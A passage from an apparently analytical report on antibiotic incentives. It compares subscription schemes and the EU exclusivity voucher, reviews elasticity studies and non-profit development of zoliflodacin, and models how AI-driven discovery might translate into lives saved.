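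### Proposals in the United States

The PASTEUR Act, first introduced in Congress in 2020, would create subscription contracts on a far larger scale. The 2023 version would have set aside $6 billion for contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion each, enough for two to eight drugs. The proposed contracts are about the right size, since the US would contribute about $1.5 billion per drug over ten years if it paid in proportion to its share of the G7's economic output.

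Congress has not passed any version. Another bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, raised the issue again in 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

PASTEUR has failed to pass for six years, so investors will discount the payments it promises. If they see a one-in-five chance that a $1.5 billion contract will exist when their drug wins approval, they should value it at $300 million at most. A smaller payment already in law could influence what companies do today more than PASTEUR does.

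Supporters of these bills have to persuade taxpayers to spend billions on drugs that hospitals hardly buy. Critics who think the recent drugs add little would say that hospitals are right not to buy more. Whether the money is well spent depends on how strictly the government chooses which drugs to pay for. With $6 billion, it could pay for two excellent antibiotics or for eight that closely resemble existing ones, and companies will find the second kind easier to supply.

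### The European voucher

The European Parliament gave final approval to a reform of medicines law on 25 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs*, 2026). The reform includes a transferable exclusivity voucher, which lets the developer of a priority antimicrobial delay competition for a different medicine by a year. A developer with no profitable medicine of its own can sell the voucher to a company that has one.

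The voucher needs no government budget, but health systems still pay for it. Suppose a medicine has sales of €400 million a year, and cheap copies would halve that in their first year. Delaying the copies by a year costs health systems €200 million. A small antibiotic developer has to sell its voucher for less than that so the buyer can profit. If the price is €150 million, the buyer keeps a quarter of the money despite having done nothing about resistance. The developer's share is worth about a tenth of the payments that Evans and colleagues recommend, both valued at the time of approval.

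Developers also can't know in advance how much a voucher will be worth. Its value depends on which medicines are about to lose protection when the antibiotic is approved, and on how many other vouchers are for sale. A company deciding whether to start a ten-year project would find a fixed sum easier to plan around.

Once the developer has sold the voucher, it has no further reason to keep an unprofitable antibiotic on the market unless the rules require it to. The reform's second measure could help. It allows, but does not require, EU countries to join a subscription scheme that guarantees revenue or purchase volumes for several years, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). The centre published the statement on behalf of a German network that campaigns for new antibiotics. The network now wants Germany to work out how to finance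 its part.

| Scheme | What the developer gets | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English pilot | Up to £10 million a year per drug | Two contracts began in July 2022 |
| Permanent UK scheme | £5–20 million a year from England, plus smaller fees from the other nations | Contracts due to start in 2027 |
| Swedish guarantee | At least SEK 4 million a year per drug | Pilot began in 2020 |
| Japanese guarantee | Part of the income lost to restricted use | Pilot began in 2023 |
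| PASTEUR Act | $750 million to $3 billion per contract in the 2023 version | Not passed |
| EU voucher | An extra year of exclusivity for another medicine | Parliament gave final approval in November 2026 |
| EU voluntary subscription | Guaranteed revenue or purchases over several years | Approved with the voucher, but countries must choose to join |

### Judging the pilot

The ABPI, the drug industry's association, declared the English pilot a success in *UK antibiotic subscription model key to supporting antibiotic investment*. Rebecca Glover of the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine wrote in The Lancet in 2023 that a year into the pilot there was still no robust evaluation, and that the government had not said in advance how it would measure success. The pilot did show that a health service can value an antibiotic, agree a fee and write supply duties into a contract, which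 nobody had done before on this scale. But the government introduced the scheme to encourage new drugs, and there is no evidence on whether it does.

The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, asked in 2025 how the government would track and publish the scheme's results, including any effect on research. PIRU, a government-funded research unit, has since looked at whether those results can be measured. Its *Evaluability assessment of the antimicrobial resistance (AMR) subscription model* reports that there has been no independent evaluation and that most of the intended effects will take a long time to appear. Few patients receive these drugs, so even their effect on health in England will be hard to detect.

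It is too early for subscription payments to have affected drug approvals. A project started on the day the contracts began would reach approval in about 2032 if it took the average development time. The recent fall in the number of antibacterials in human trials is also weak evidence against subscriptions, because the fees were too small and too recent to have changed that number.

PIRU thinks that researchers could usefully study how companies and investors are behaving now, including how many bid for contracts and what they have in development. They could also study whether other countries copy the scheme. This may matter more, since England's fee can only attract new projects if larger economies add their own. The EU's decision to allow joint subscriptions is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much England influenced it, because Sweden acted first and many European experts had been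 recommending such payments for years.

### Paying for drugs that already exist

Regulators had approved both drugs in the pilot before the contracts began, so the fees cannot have caused anyone to discover them. Pfizer and Shionogi are also large companies that did not need the fees to stay in business, so much of the money may have been a windfall.

Defenders reply that investors learn how a government will treat future drugs from how it treats present ones. Once a drug exists, its owner has already spent the research money and may accept any price that covers the cost of supply, so a government that wants to save money can wait until then and offer very little. Investors know this, and many will stay away unless they see governments pay more than they have to. Paying well for an existing drug is an expensive way to build that trust, but a promise alone might not work.

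The fee also keeps the drug available. Even a large company may drop an approved antibiotic, as Merck did when it withdrew Recarbrio from the US. A yearly fee suits this purpose better than a single prize on approval, because the costs that helped bankrupt Achaogen continue for years after approval.

How persuasive this is depends on whether the government keeps paying. A three-year contract that it may not renew is a rather weak signal to someone planning ten years ahead, and so is a start date that slips by about a year. A government could also send the same signal for less money by paying enough for existing drugs to cover their supply and post-approval costs, and committing by law to higher fees for useful drugs that have not yet entered trials.

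The windfall should shrink with time. NHS England opened the first tender to drugs already on the market, but it proposed to limit later tenders mainly to drugs approved in the UK since the previous one or about to be. In about ten years, most of the drugs that qualify will come from projects whose owners knew about the scheme when they started them.

### How development responds to revenue

After decades of research, economists agree that drug companies develop more drugs when they expect to earn more, but they disagree widely about how many more. They usually express the response as an elasticity, the percentage increase in new drugs that follows a 1% increase in expected revenue.

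Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the US population to measure how market size affects drug development. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for medicines that middle-aged people take expanded, and the market for those that young people take shrank. Companies could predict this change, and no laboratory discovery had caused it, so it is a good way to separate the effect of demand from that of scientific progress. They found that a 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new non-generic drugs.

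Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales data from 14 countries and found a far weaker response. Their preferred elasticity is 0.23, so a 10% larger market would lead to about 2.3% more new drugs. They calculate that each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra revenue, very close to the $2.6 billion that Evans and colleagues estimated from the costs of a single antibiotic project.

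Part of the difference comes from what the two teams measured. Acemoglu and Linn estimated the potential US market from people's ages and incomes, while Dubois and colleagues estimated the revenue drugs would earn in many countries. If an ageing population also attracts more public research, or if other countries are ageing too, a 1% change in the US measure may accompany a much larger change in the revenue companies expect. The studies also cover different periods. Acemoglu and Linn studied approvals from 1970 to 2000, and new drugs may have become harder to find since then.

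Simple arithmetic also favours the lower figure. If the elasticity is constant, the extra revenue needed for one more drug is

average revenue per drug ÷ elasticity.

With an elasticity of 4, companies would develop another drug each time the market grew by a quarter of an average drug's revenue, which would seldom cover the cost of development. With an elasticity of 0.23, the market has to grow by more than four times an average drug's revenue for each additional drug. That is a lot, but it is easier to believe, because companies in a growing market also spend more on rival versions of the same drug and on marketing.

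These estimates lead to very different forecasts for antibiotics. New antibiotics earn about $46 million a year on average, or $460 million over ten years. DRIVE-AB's proposed reward of $1 billion, on top of sales, would roughly triple the ten-year total.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | New antibiotics over 30 years, if there would be four without the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 0.23 | About 5 |
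| DRIVE-AB's own simulation | About 1.3 (implied) | 16 to 20 |
| Acemoglu and Linn | 4 | About 400 |

The last figure is absurd because it applies Acemoglu and Linn's estimate, which is for gradual changes, to a market that triples in size. The gap between the other two matters for policy. If Dubois and colleagues' figure applied, a government would pay about five rewards for each extra drug, and it might do better spending the money on diagnostics or infection control.

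That figure is probably too pessimistic for antibiotics, because it is an average across markets in which many projects were already profitable. Most antibiotic projects are not, and a large enough reward could make many of them profitable at once. A small reward might therefore attract no companies, while one just large enough to make projects profitable might attract several. DRIVE-AB's simulation works more like this, but its results depend on assumed costs that Outterson considers too low. The true response to a reward of that size may well lie between the two estimates, though it could be lower than both if the reward is too small to make projects profitable.

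Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, studied policies that suddenly made certain vaccines more profitable, which is closer to what a subscription does. In 1991, US officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants. Medicare began to cover flu vaccination in 1993, and an earlier law protected makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. Finkelstein compared the diseases affected by these policies with similar unaffected diseases, and found that the number of new vaccine trials for the affected diseases rose about 2.5-fold.

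The study's result can't be read as an elasticity without knowing how much each policy added to expected profits. The study also counts trials, most of which don't lead to an approved product. In addition, the policies worked partly by increasing vaccine use, whereas reserve antibiotics are meant to be used sparingly. But the study is the most direct evidence that companies respond when a government improves the market for a neglected product.

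Finkelstein did not find a matching increase in preclinical work or patents. Companies seem to have started human trials of vaccines they could already make. Antibiotic developers also have plenty of preclinical candidates, and AI is adding to them. If they respond as vaccine makers did, a large and credible subscription payment could bring more of those candidates into trials within a few years, well before it led to any new discoveries. Better candidates would make the payment more effective, because developers would have something worth testing when the money became available.

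## Non-profit development as another route to patients

Subscription payments are meant to make antibiotics profitable enough for companies to develop. A non-profit has to cover its costs, but it doesn't have to pay investors a return for waiting ten years. Non-profit development is the best reason to think AI could help patients even if the market keeps failing. If AI made development cheap enough, governments and charities could pay for the trials and let a manufacturer sell the drug for little more than it costs to supply. One new antibiotic, zoliflodacin, has already won approval in roughly this way, though without AI.

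### Zoliflodacin

Zoliflodacin treats gonorrhoea, a disease with about 82 million new infections a year. Only one recommended treatment remains, an injection of ceftriaxone. GARDP's *Zoliflodacin* cites WHO surveillance data in which resistance to ceftriaxone rose from 0.8% to 5% between 2022 and 2024.

AstraZeneca discovered the drug and completed a successful phase 1 trial in 2014, according to a case study by GARDP (2026). But it was moving out of this kind of infection research, so in 2015 it put its antibacterial projects into a new company, Entasis. A US government institute, NIAID, sponsored the phase 2 trial, which finished the same year. Entasis then needed a partner for phase 3. In 2017 GARDP agreed to fund and run the trial, and to develop a final version of the drug that would stay stable in hot, humid climates.

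GARDP says it spent about €35 million directly on the late-stage trials, the formulation, the first regulatory submissions and some work on access. This is very low for an antibiotic, but it excludes what AstraZeneca and NIAID had already spent. An opinion writer in The Washington Post (2023) credited a non-profit with "the heavy lifting of getting it from lab to clinic", which is fair only for the last part of the drug's development.

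Most of GARDP's money for the project came from governments. GARDP (2025) lists Germany, the UK, Japan, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Luxembourg, along with the European Commission, the Canton of Geneva, the South African Medical Research Council and a private foundation. Sinead Delany-Moretlwe, one of the South African investigators, told Health Policy Watch that heavy earlier investment in HIV trials had given the country's scientists the capacity to run trials like this one.

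Luckey, Balasegaram and colleagues (2026) report the phase 3 results in *Zoliflodacin versus ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for treatment of uncomplicated urogenital gonorrhoea*. They randomly assigned 930 people in five countries, nearly half of them in South Africa, to one of two treatments. Two thirds took a single oral dose of zoliflodacin, and the rest received the ceftriaxone injection plus another antibiotic, azithromycin. About six days later, laboratory staff who didn't know who had received which treatment checked whether the bacteria were gone.

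The team counted 90.9% of patients on zoliflodacin as cured, compared with 96.2% of those on the standard treatment. The difference of 5.3 percentage points (confidence interval 1.4 to 8.6) fell within the 12-point margin. The team had raised the margin to 12 points after the trial began. This would normally be suspicious, but they based the change on data pooled across the two groups, and the result would also have met a 10-point margin.

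Most of the apparent failures were patients who missed the test or had no usable result. Among those with results, the cure rates were 96.8% for zoliflodacin and 100% for the standard treatment. The laboratory still found the bacteria in 15 patients, all of whom had taken zoliflodacin. GARDP's case study calls the drug as effective as the standard treatment, which is slightly too generous, because it was a little less effective, by an amount the trial's designers had decided was acceptable.

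The trial also couldn't test zoliflodacin's main purpose, which is to treat infections that resist ceftriaxone. A fair comparison needs a standard treatment that works, and by US criteria none of the genital samples were resistant to ceftriaxone. Laboratory tests suggest that zoliflodacin will work against resistant strains. If it does, and ceftriaxone fails in every resistant infection, zoliflodacin becomes the better choice once more than about 3% of infections are resistant. The true threshold is probably higher, because ceftriaxone may still cure some infections that look resistant in the laboratory. In Viet Nam, where Luckey and colleagues cite resistance in 27% of samples in 2023, zoliflodacin could already be much better.

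### Approval and early access

Entasis, by then part of Innoviva, applied for US approval on 15 April 2025, according to the FDA's *Integrated Review* (2025). The FDA approved the drug on 12 December, two years and nine months after the trial stopped enrolling patients. The FDA's review took less than eight months of that time. AI might have shortened the analysis and paperwork, provided the other studies in the application were ready.

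Innoviva's subsidiary keeps the rights to the drug in the major markets of North America, the European Union and Asia-Pacific, while GARDP can register and sell it in more than three quarters of the world's countries, including all the poorest ones. For GARDP's territory, the Indian company Aurigene makes the drug and another Indian company, Dr. Reddy's, holds the licences, starting with Thailand and South Africa. This division of territory lets Innoviva charge more in rich countries without deciding the price elsewhere. The Access to Medicine Foundation calls the partners' plan for access and stewardship robust.

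Thailand approved zoliflodacin in June 2026, and the European Medicines Agency has accepted an application for review, according to GARDP's *Zoliflodacin accepted for review by EMA as potential new gonorrhoea treatment* (2026). In countries without the drug, doctors can request it through a managed access programme for patients whose gonorrhoea has not responded to ceftriaxone or has tested resistant to it.

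Few patients seem to have benefited from zoliflodacin so far. When the drug was approved, World Pharma Today reported that Innoviva planned to launch it in the second half of 2026 and had not set a price. Innoviva (2026) reported $36.6 million in US sales for April to June, and three other products accounted for all but $0.3 million of that. *Zoliflodacin Holds Gonorrhea Cure Rates in Chlamydia Coinfected Patients* (Parkinson, 2026) reported that the company's chief medical officer, David Altarac, was still waiting for US and WHO treatment recommendations in October. It is too early to conclude either that access has failed or that approval has benefited patients.

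Gonorrhoea is unusually well suited to non-profit drug development. Investigators screened 1,011 people at the clinics included in the analysis and enrolled 930, while Achaogen screened about 2,000 to enrol 39 in its trial of highly resistant infections. Gonorrhoea patients visit a clinic, take one dose and return within about a week, so a trial costs far less per patient than one in intensive care.

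The potential market is also much larger than for a reserve antibiotic. If 1% of the world's gonorrhoea patients took zoliflodacin, a price of about $43 a course would cover assumed post-approval costs of $35 million a year. At 10%, the price could fall to about $4. Delany-Moretlwe thinks zoliflodacin would make sense as a first-line treatment if it is affordable, partly because that would spare ceftriaxone for other infections. But wider use would give the bacteria more chances to become resistant.

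### A comparison with sleeping sickness

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit that helped to found GARDP, has worked this way for longer. One of its drugs, fexinidazole, treats sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. DNDi found fexinidazole in 2005 while searching for old compounds that companies had abandoned. It ran the trials, and Sanofi handled manufacturing and registration.

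| | Zoliflodacin | Fexinidazole |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit's spending | About €35 million | About €55 million |
| Non-profit's first involvement | 2017, after phase 2 | 2005, before human trials by DNDi |
| First major regulatory decision | US approval, December 2025 | Favourable European opinion, November 2018 |
| Patients in the main trial | 930 | 394 |
| Success rate, new drug and standard treatment | 91% and 96% | 91% and 98% |

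Both drugs were slightly less effective than the standard treatment but much easier to give. Fexinidazole is a ten-day course of tablets, while the older treatment for advanced disease required infusions in hospital. A small loss of effectiveness can be worthwhile if many more patients get treated, and a non-profit can choose a drug for that reason even when the drug would bring in no extra revenue.

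Fexinidazole took 13 years, so the non-profit route isn't necessarily fast. Both projects started with a molecule that a company had already found, so they provide little evidence about the cost of developing a drug from scratch. DNDi has estimated that a wholly new drug costs it €60–190 million, including failures. That is well below most estimates for commercial development, though DNDi's figures leave out much of what its partners contribute.

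The two drugs differ most in how they reach patients. Health services now report fewer than 1,000 cases of sleeping sickness in a typical year, and Sanofi donates the medicine through WHO. A company can afford to donate a drug for a rare disease, but it would be much harder to do so for even a small share of 82 million infections.

### Who would pay for an AI-found antibiotic

Phare Bio is trying to build a non-profit route to patients for antibiotics found with AI. It works with James Collins's laboratory at MIT, including on improved versions of the designed compounds NG1 and DN1. It launched in 2020 with support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme run by TED, and has also received support from Google.org. Its largest known award is the US government grant of up to $27 million to help advance 15 AI-generated candidates.

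The grant provides at most $1.8 million for each of the 15 candidates, which can pay for useful laboratory and animal work but not for trials. GARDP's late-stage work on zoliflodacin alone cost more than the whole grant. At the usual success rates, four or five of the 15 would enter human trials and, on average, fewer than one would win approval, though better predictions of toxicity might improve those odds.

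Phare Bio's chief executive, Akhila Kosaraju, describes its funding plan in a sponsored article, Global Cause's *How generative AI is transforming antibiotic discovery*. Grants and charity will pay for the riskiest preclinical studies, and commercial partners or spin-off companies will pay for the expensive trials. This solves the problem of funding the preclinical studies but not the trials, because a commercial partner will still consider how much the drug can earn, just as it would if a company had discovered it. Kosaraju concedes in the article for GARDP that AI can't solve the antibiotic crisis without better economic incentives.

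Other funders cover some of the later stages. CARB-X pays for projects from early laboratory research to the end of phase 1. Its awards are often small. On 3 December, for example, CARB-X (2026) announced $1.4 million for Blacksmith Medicines to evaluate an oral drug for resistant diarrhoeal infections. If such a drug passes phase 1, its owner has to find another funder for phase 2.

More than 20 large drug companies and their partners committed about $1 billion to the AMR Action Fund in 2020, aiming to bring two to four new antibiotics to patients by 2030. The fund mainly invests in companies with drugs in phase 2 or 3. It buys a stake in the developer instead of making a grant as a charity would, so it needs some prospect that the drug or the company will be worth money later. It isn't designed to cover the continuing losses of an approved antibiotic.

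A drug discovered with AI might move from Phare Bio to CARB-X and then to the AMR Action Fund or GARDP. Each transfer takes time and gives the next funder a chance to say no. Despite good results, it took about two years for zoliflodacin to get a phase 3 partner and another two for the first patient to enter phase 3.

### How many drugs the money could carry

A rough calculation can use $200 million a year for late-stage antibiotic development outside ordinary commercial investment, since nobody publishes a single budget for it. Half of that is the AMR Action Fund's $1 billion spread over ten years. The other half is an assumption about what GARDP, the US agency BARDA and similar bodies could spend on late-stage antibiotic trials.

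If each programme cost about $40 million, roughly what GARDP spent on zoliflodacin, this budget could fund five new programmes a year. It could fund only two a year for hospital drugs, because one phase 3 trial for hospital pneumonia costs about $100 million on the estimate used earlier. With each lasting three or four years, six to eight of these hospital programmes would be under way at once.

To double the number of new programmes, the cost of each would have to fall by half. Trial costs would have to fall by more than half, because each programme's cost also includes formulation and regulatory work. If trials made up 70% of the cost, they would need to become 71% cheaper.

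AI could plausibly achieve part of this. In the earlier example, faster diagnosis meant a trial had to recruit about a third fewer patients. If costs fell in proportion, the budget could start three hospital programmes a year instead of two. This large improvement would come from better diagnosis during trials rather than from faster discovery.

But this assumes that somebody else pays once a drug is approved. If the funders also have to keep it on sale, the cost of each new programme is

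T + p × L × S,

where T is the cost of the late-stage trials, p is the chance that they lead to approval, L is the number of years of support, and S is the yearly gap between post-approval costs and sales. Suppose T is $100 million, p is 80% and L is ten years, and ignore interest. The table shows how many programmes a budget of $200 million a year could start in the long run.

| Yearly gap after approval | Programmes started per year | If trials cost half as much | If trials were free |
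|---|---|---|---|
| None, because sales cover the costs | 2.0 | 4.0 | No limit from this budget |
| $19 million | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| $35 million | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

In the middle row, sales are $16 million a year, the median for recent antibiotics, and post-approval costs are $35 million. Even free trials would not double the number of programmes there, because most of the money would go to drugs already approved. A larger budget would raise every figure in the table but wouldn't change this pattern.

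Non-profits may be able to supply a drug for less than the $35 million a year used in the calculation, especially if they use Indian manufacturers and do little marketing. They can also share the work with a company that sells several products. Innoviva, for example, sells its antibiotics alongside a drug for dangerously low blood pressure, and earns about $60 million a quarter in royalties on GSK's respiratory medicines. A company like that can keep a slow-selling antibiotic on the market for longer than Achaogen could, though it may still decide not to.

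### Donors and failed projects

A manufacturer needs income every year, but donors usually make grants for a few years at a time, and their priorities can change with a new government, a pandemic or a budget cut. Luxembourg and one private foundation helped pay for zoliflodacin but are not on the list of current supporters that GARDP published when the drug was approved. Their grants may have ended as planned, but GARDP still had to find its next grants from other donors.

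Contagion Live's *The Increasing Burden of Multidrug-Resistant Neisseria Gonorrhoeae* (2026), a clinical review, warns that zoliflodacin may not stay on the market, even if it is convenient and effective, if patients can't afford it and no public-private partnerships support it. A subscription payment could provide that support. Non-profit development would lower the government's payment, because the fee would need to cover supply and monitoring but not a return on the money spent on trials.

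The low costs reported for non-profit drugs also come mostly from projects that succeeded. Luckey and colleagues mention two other newer drugs, solithromycin and delafloxacin, that failed to match ceftriaxone in phase 3 trials for gonorrhoea. A fourth drug, gepotidacin, succeeded. If a non-profit had backed all four at €35 million each, it would have spent €70 million per success, not counting any drugs that failed earlier in development.

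GARDP now has another gonorrhoea drug, Debio1453, in its portfolio. If it also reaches patients for a few tens of millions of euros, that will be better evidence that the approach can be repeated. If it fails, any estimate of the approach's average cost should still include what GARDP spent on it.

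## Forecasting benefits to patients from gains in AI discovery

Most forecasts about AI and medicine are about how quickly AI will find drugs or how well those drugs will sell. To estimate how many patients will benefit, a forecaster has to multiply the effects of every step from discovery to treatment. With plausible figures for antibiotics, tripling the number of drug candidates saves few extra lives unless someone also funds more trials. The largest uncertainties are about what happens after approval.

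### From candidates to lives saved

A simple formula for the number of deaths that new antibiotics avert is

deaths averted = min(C, T) × a × s × E × u × h × Y,

where min(C, T) is the smaller of C and T.

| Term | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| C | Candidates that become ready for human trials each year | 20 |
| T | Trial places: candidates that funders will pay to start testing each year, and to keep testing as long as they succeed | 10 |
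| a | Chance that a candidate entering trials wins approval | 16% |
| s | Chance that an approved drug stays on sale | 60% |
| E | Eligible patients: people each year whom the drug would help more than any existing drug | 100,000 |
| u | Share of eligible patients who receive it | 10% |
| h | Health gained per treated patient, as a fall in the risk of death | 10 percentage points |
| Y | Years of use that fit into the forecast period | 21 |

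The last term allows for delays. Suppose a project needs two years of preclinical work, six years of trials and regulatory review, and one year for launch. A drug from a project that starts today reaches patients after nine years, which leaves six years of use in a 15-year forecast. A project that starts next year leaves five, so starting one project a year gives 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 years of use in total. Projects that start after the first six years contribute nothing before the forecast ends. The formula leaves out drugs already in trials.

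The starting values are illustrative, though published data support some of them. Ten trial places and a 16% success rate give 1.6 approvals a year, close to the US rate of 15 in the ten years from 2012 to 2021. About 57% of the antibiotics approved between 1980 and 2009 were still on sale when Outterson counted them. The share treated is slightly above the 7% that Mishra and colleagues estimated for eight poorer countries. The number of eligible patients and the health gain are little more than guesses.

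With these values, each drug on sale saves 1,000 lives a year, and the total over 15 years is about 20,000.

### Three cases

**Case 1: AI triples the number of candidates, but trial places stay fixed.** Funders can now choose the best ten of 60 candidates each year instead of the best ten of 20. How much this helps depends on how well they can tell good candidates from bad ones. If the candidates' true chances of approval average 12.8% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, the average chance among those chosen is roughly

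a = 12.8% + i × r × 8%.

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true chances of approval, and i measures how selective the funders are. The value of i is 0.8 if they fund the half of the candidates with the highest predicted chances, and 1.5 if they fund the top sixth. If r is 0.5, tripling the number of candidates raises the chance of approval from 16% to 19% and the number of lives saved from 20,000 to 24,000.

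Doubling the candidates again, to 120 a year, would raise the chance of approval only to about 20%. Better predictions would help more. If r rose from 0.5 to 0.9 with 60 candidates, the chance would be about 24%.

**Case 2: AI also makes candidates more likely to succeed in trials.** The early record of AI-found drugs for other diseases suggests that the phase 1 pass rate might rise from 62.5% to 90%. If it does, and later pass rates stay the same, the chance of approval rises to 27% and the drugs save 34,000 lives.

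This assumes that funders pay for the extra phase 2 and 3 trials caused by fewer early failures. In the earlier economic example, the same improvement raised expected trial costs by 36%. If the budget were fixed, funders could start only about seven candidates a year instead of ten, and the number of lives saved would fall to 25,000, barely more than in Case 1.

**In case 3, payment reform also doubles trial places, from ten to 20, and keeps 90% of approved drugs on sale.** The drugs save about 95,000 lives. The chance of approval falls to 25% because funders have to accept some weaker candidates to fill the extra places.

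| Case | Trials started each year | Chance of approval | Chance of staying on sale | Lives saved over 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 16% | 60% | 20,000 |
| Case 1: more candidates | 10 | 19% | 60% | 24,000 |
| Case 2: more trial success as well | 10 | 27% | 60% | 34,000 |
| Case 3: payment reform as well | 20 | 25% | 90% | 95,000 |
| Payment reform without AI | 20 | 13% | 90% | 49,000 |

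Payment reform helps patients more than AI does in this example, but the two work much better together. The reform gives funders the money to fill 20 places, but without AI they would have to take every candidate, good or bad. With AI, they have enough candidates to choose the better ones.

Case 3 also assumes that the reform takes effect immediately, though Congress has already spent six years considering the PASTEUR Act. If the extra trial places arrived three years late, the number of lives saved would fall to about 63,000, because the earliest projects have the most time to help patients.

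### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time across a range that seems plausible. The last column gives lives saved at the better end of the range divided by lives saved at the worse end.

| Input | Range | Better result ÷ worse result |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates each year, with ten trial places | 20 to 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of staying on sale | 40% to 90% | 2.3 |
| Trial places each year, with 20 candidates | 5 to 20 | 2.9 |
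| Chance of approval | 10% to 30% | 3 |
| Delay from start of project to use | 11 to 7 years | 3.6 |
| Eligible patients per drug each year | 30,000 to 300,000 | 10 |
| Share of eligible patients treated | 3% to 30% | 10 |
| Fall in the risk of death | 3 to 30 percentage points | 10 |

The benefit to patients depends most on how many are eligible for a drug, what share of them receive it, and how much it helps each one. It depends least on the number of drug candidates, which is the input AI is most certain to increase. The three most important inputs all depend on what happens once a drug exists, but AI could still affect them through the kind of drug it helps discover. A drug for an infection that nothing else treats would have more eligible patients and a larger benefit for each one, and a cheap tablet would probably reach a larger share of them.

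Delay matters more for lives saved than it did for profits. Cutting two years from the total delay saves 71% more lives within 15 years, whereas earlier approval did little for the finances of an antibiotic with small sales. The gain is this large partly because the forecast is short. Over 40 years, the same cut would save only 13% more lives.

The errors in a forecast like this multiply. If every input were at the worse end of its range, new antibiotics would save about 50 lives in 15 years, and if every input were at the better end, they would save more than five million. Neither is likely, because some errors will probably cancel out. If the errors are unrelated, the overall error F follows from the individual ones:

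ln F = √((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + …),

where each f is the factor by which one input could be wrong in either direction. An input with a tenfold range could be wrong by a factor of about 3.2 each way. Applied to all eight inputs, the formula gives an overall error of nearly ten, so the starting estimate of 20,000 lives means anything from about 2,000 to 200,000. The bottom three inputs account for over three quarters of the uncertainty. The true range may be wider still, because some errors go together. A government that pays too little, for instance, reduces both trial places and the chance that drugs stay on sale.

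The comparison between the cases is more reliable than the totals. Every case uses the same number of eligible patients, share of patients treated and health gain, so an error in those inputs changes every total by the same proportion.

### Upper bounds from the burden study

The two scenarios in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* give rough upper bounds. In the drug scenario, Naghavi and colleagues assumed that a regular supply of potent new antibiotics would halve deaths from resistant Gram-negative bacteria between 2021 and 2036. They estimate that this would avert 11.1 million deaths by 2050, or 28% of the deaths they expect resistance to cause from 2025. They did not model trials, prices or withdrawals. The timetable already looks too fast, since a project that starts now would typically reach approval in about 2036.

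About three quarters of the 11.1 million averted deaths are in south Asia, sub-Saharan Africa, and the combined region of east Asia, southeast Asia and Oceania. If the new drugs reached only a tenth of the patients in those three regions but had the full effect the scenario assumes elsewhere, they would avert about 3.7 million deaths in total.

The full scenario averts about 430,000 deaths a year. In the worked example, a drug that reached every eligible patient would save 10,000 lives a year, so matching the scenario would take about 43 such drugs. If each drug reached only a tenth of eligible patients, it would take about 430.

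The better-care scenario is just as optimistic. Naghavi and colleagues assumed that by 2030, patients with severe infections in poorly served countries would survive as often as patients in a country at the 85th percentile for health care. The resulting 92 million averted deaths include many unrelated to resistance, so they aren't directly comparable with the 11.1 million. Some of the benefits also overlap, because a hospital has to provide decent care to use a new antibiotic well.

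Death counts also don't reflect the expected rise in the age of those who die. Naghavi and colleagues expect people aged 70 or over to account for two thirds of the deaths due to resistance in 2050. Their totals work out to about 37 lost years of healthy life per death in 2021 and about 24 in 2050. A drug that saves the same number of lives would therefore add about a third fewer healthy years in 2050 than in 2021.

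### Amodei's compressed century

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes one of the boldest forecasts in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI that can do everything a biologist does, including planning experiments and directing laboratory work. Once such AI exists, he expects it to raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold and to fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten years. He lists reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease among the results.

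Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect the benefit. He says excellent drugs could go through much faster, as the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 did when they were approved in nine months. He thinks his forecast could still hold if each drug takes about a year, and that medicines "generally are successfully deployed and used" once they exist. He suggests that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

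His statistical point is right, and a trial of a very effective drug for resistant infections might need only 75 patients in each group. But many people could catch COVID-19, and governments had agreed to buy vaccines before the trials finished. A new reserve antibiotic usually has few patients and no guaranteed buyer. Plazomicin and Recarbrio are also clear exceptions to the view that approved medicines generally reach the people who need them.

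Amodei's assumptions about delivery greatly increase the number of lives saved in the worked example. If discovery and trials together take two years, every approved drug stays on sale, and half of eligible patients receive it, the number rises about 31-fold, even if AI finds no more drugs than today and launch still takes a year. A tenfold increase in useful drugs would multiply the number of lives saved by ten at most, since the drugs would compete for some of the same patients. Most of the gain would therefore come from solving the problems antibiotics have after discovery.

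He has since repeated his view about trials in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, speculating that they might take one year as AI gets better at designing drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier. Her examples of barriers, in extracts published on the blog Marginal Revolution in February 2026, include recruiting 1,000 patients across ten sites, working out unclear regulations and shipping vials that must stay cold. She adds that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can design much better drugs. Slow trials therefore also hold back discovery.

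Teslo objects that many diseases take years to show whether a drug works. This objection is much weaker for antibiotics, because doctors usually know the outcome within a month. Her points about recruitment and human data still apply fully.

### What expert panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI specialists, economists and others, called LEAP. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert predicted that AI-discovered drugs would make up 1.6% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, predicted 45% for 2040, even though they have tended to underestimate AI progress.

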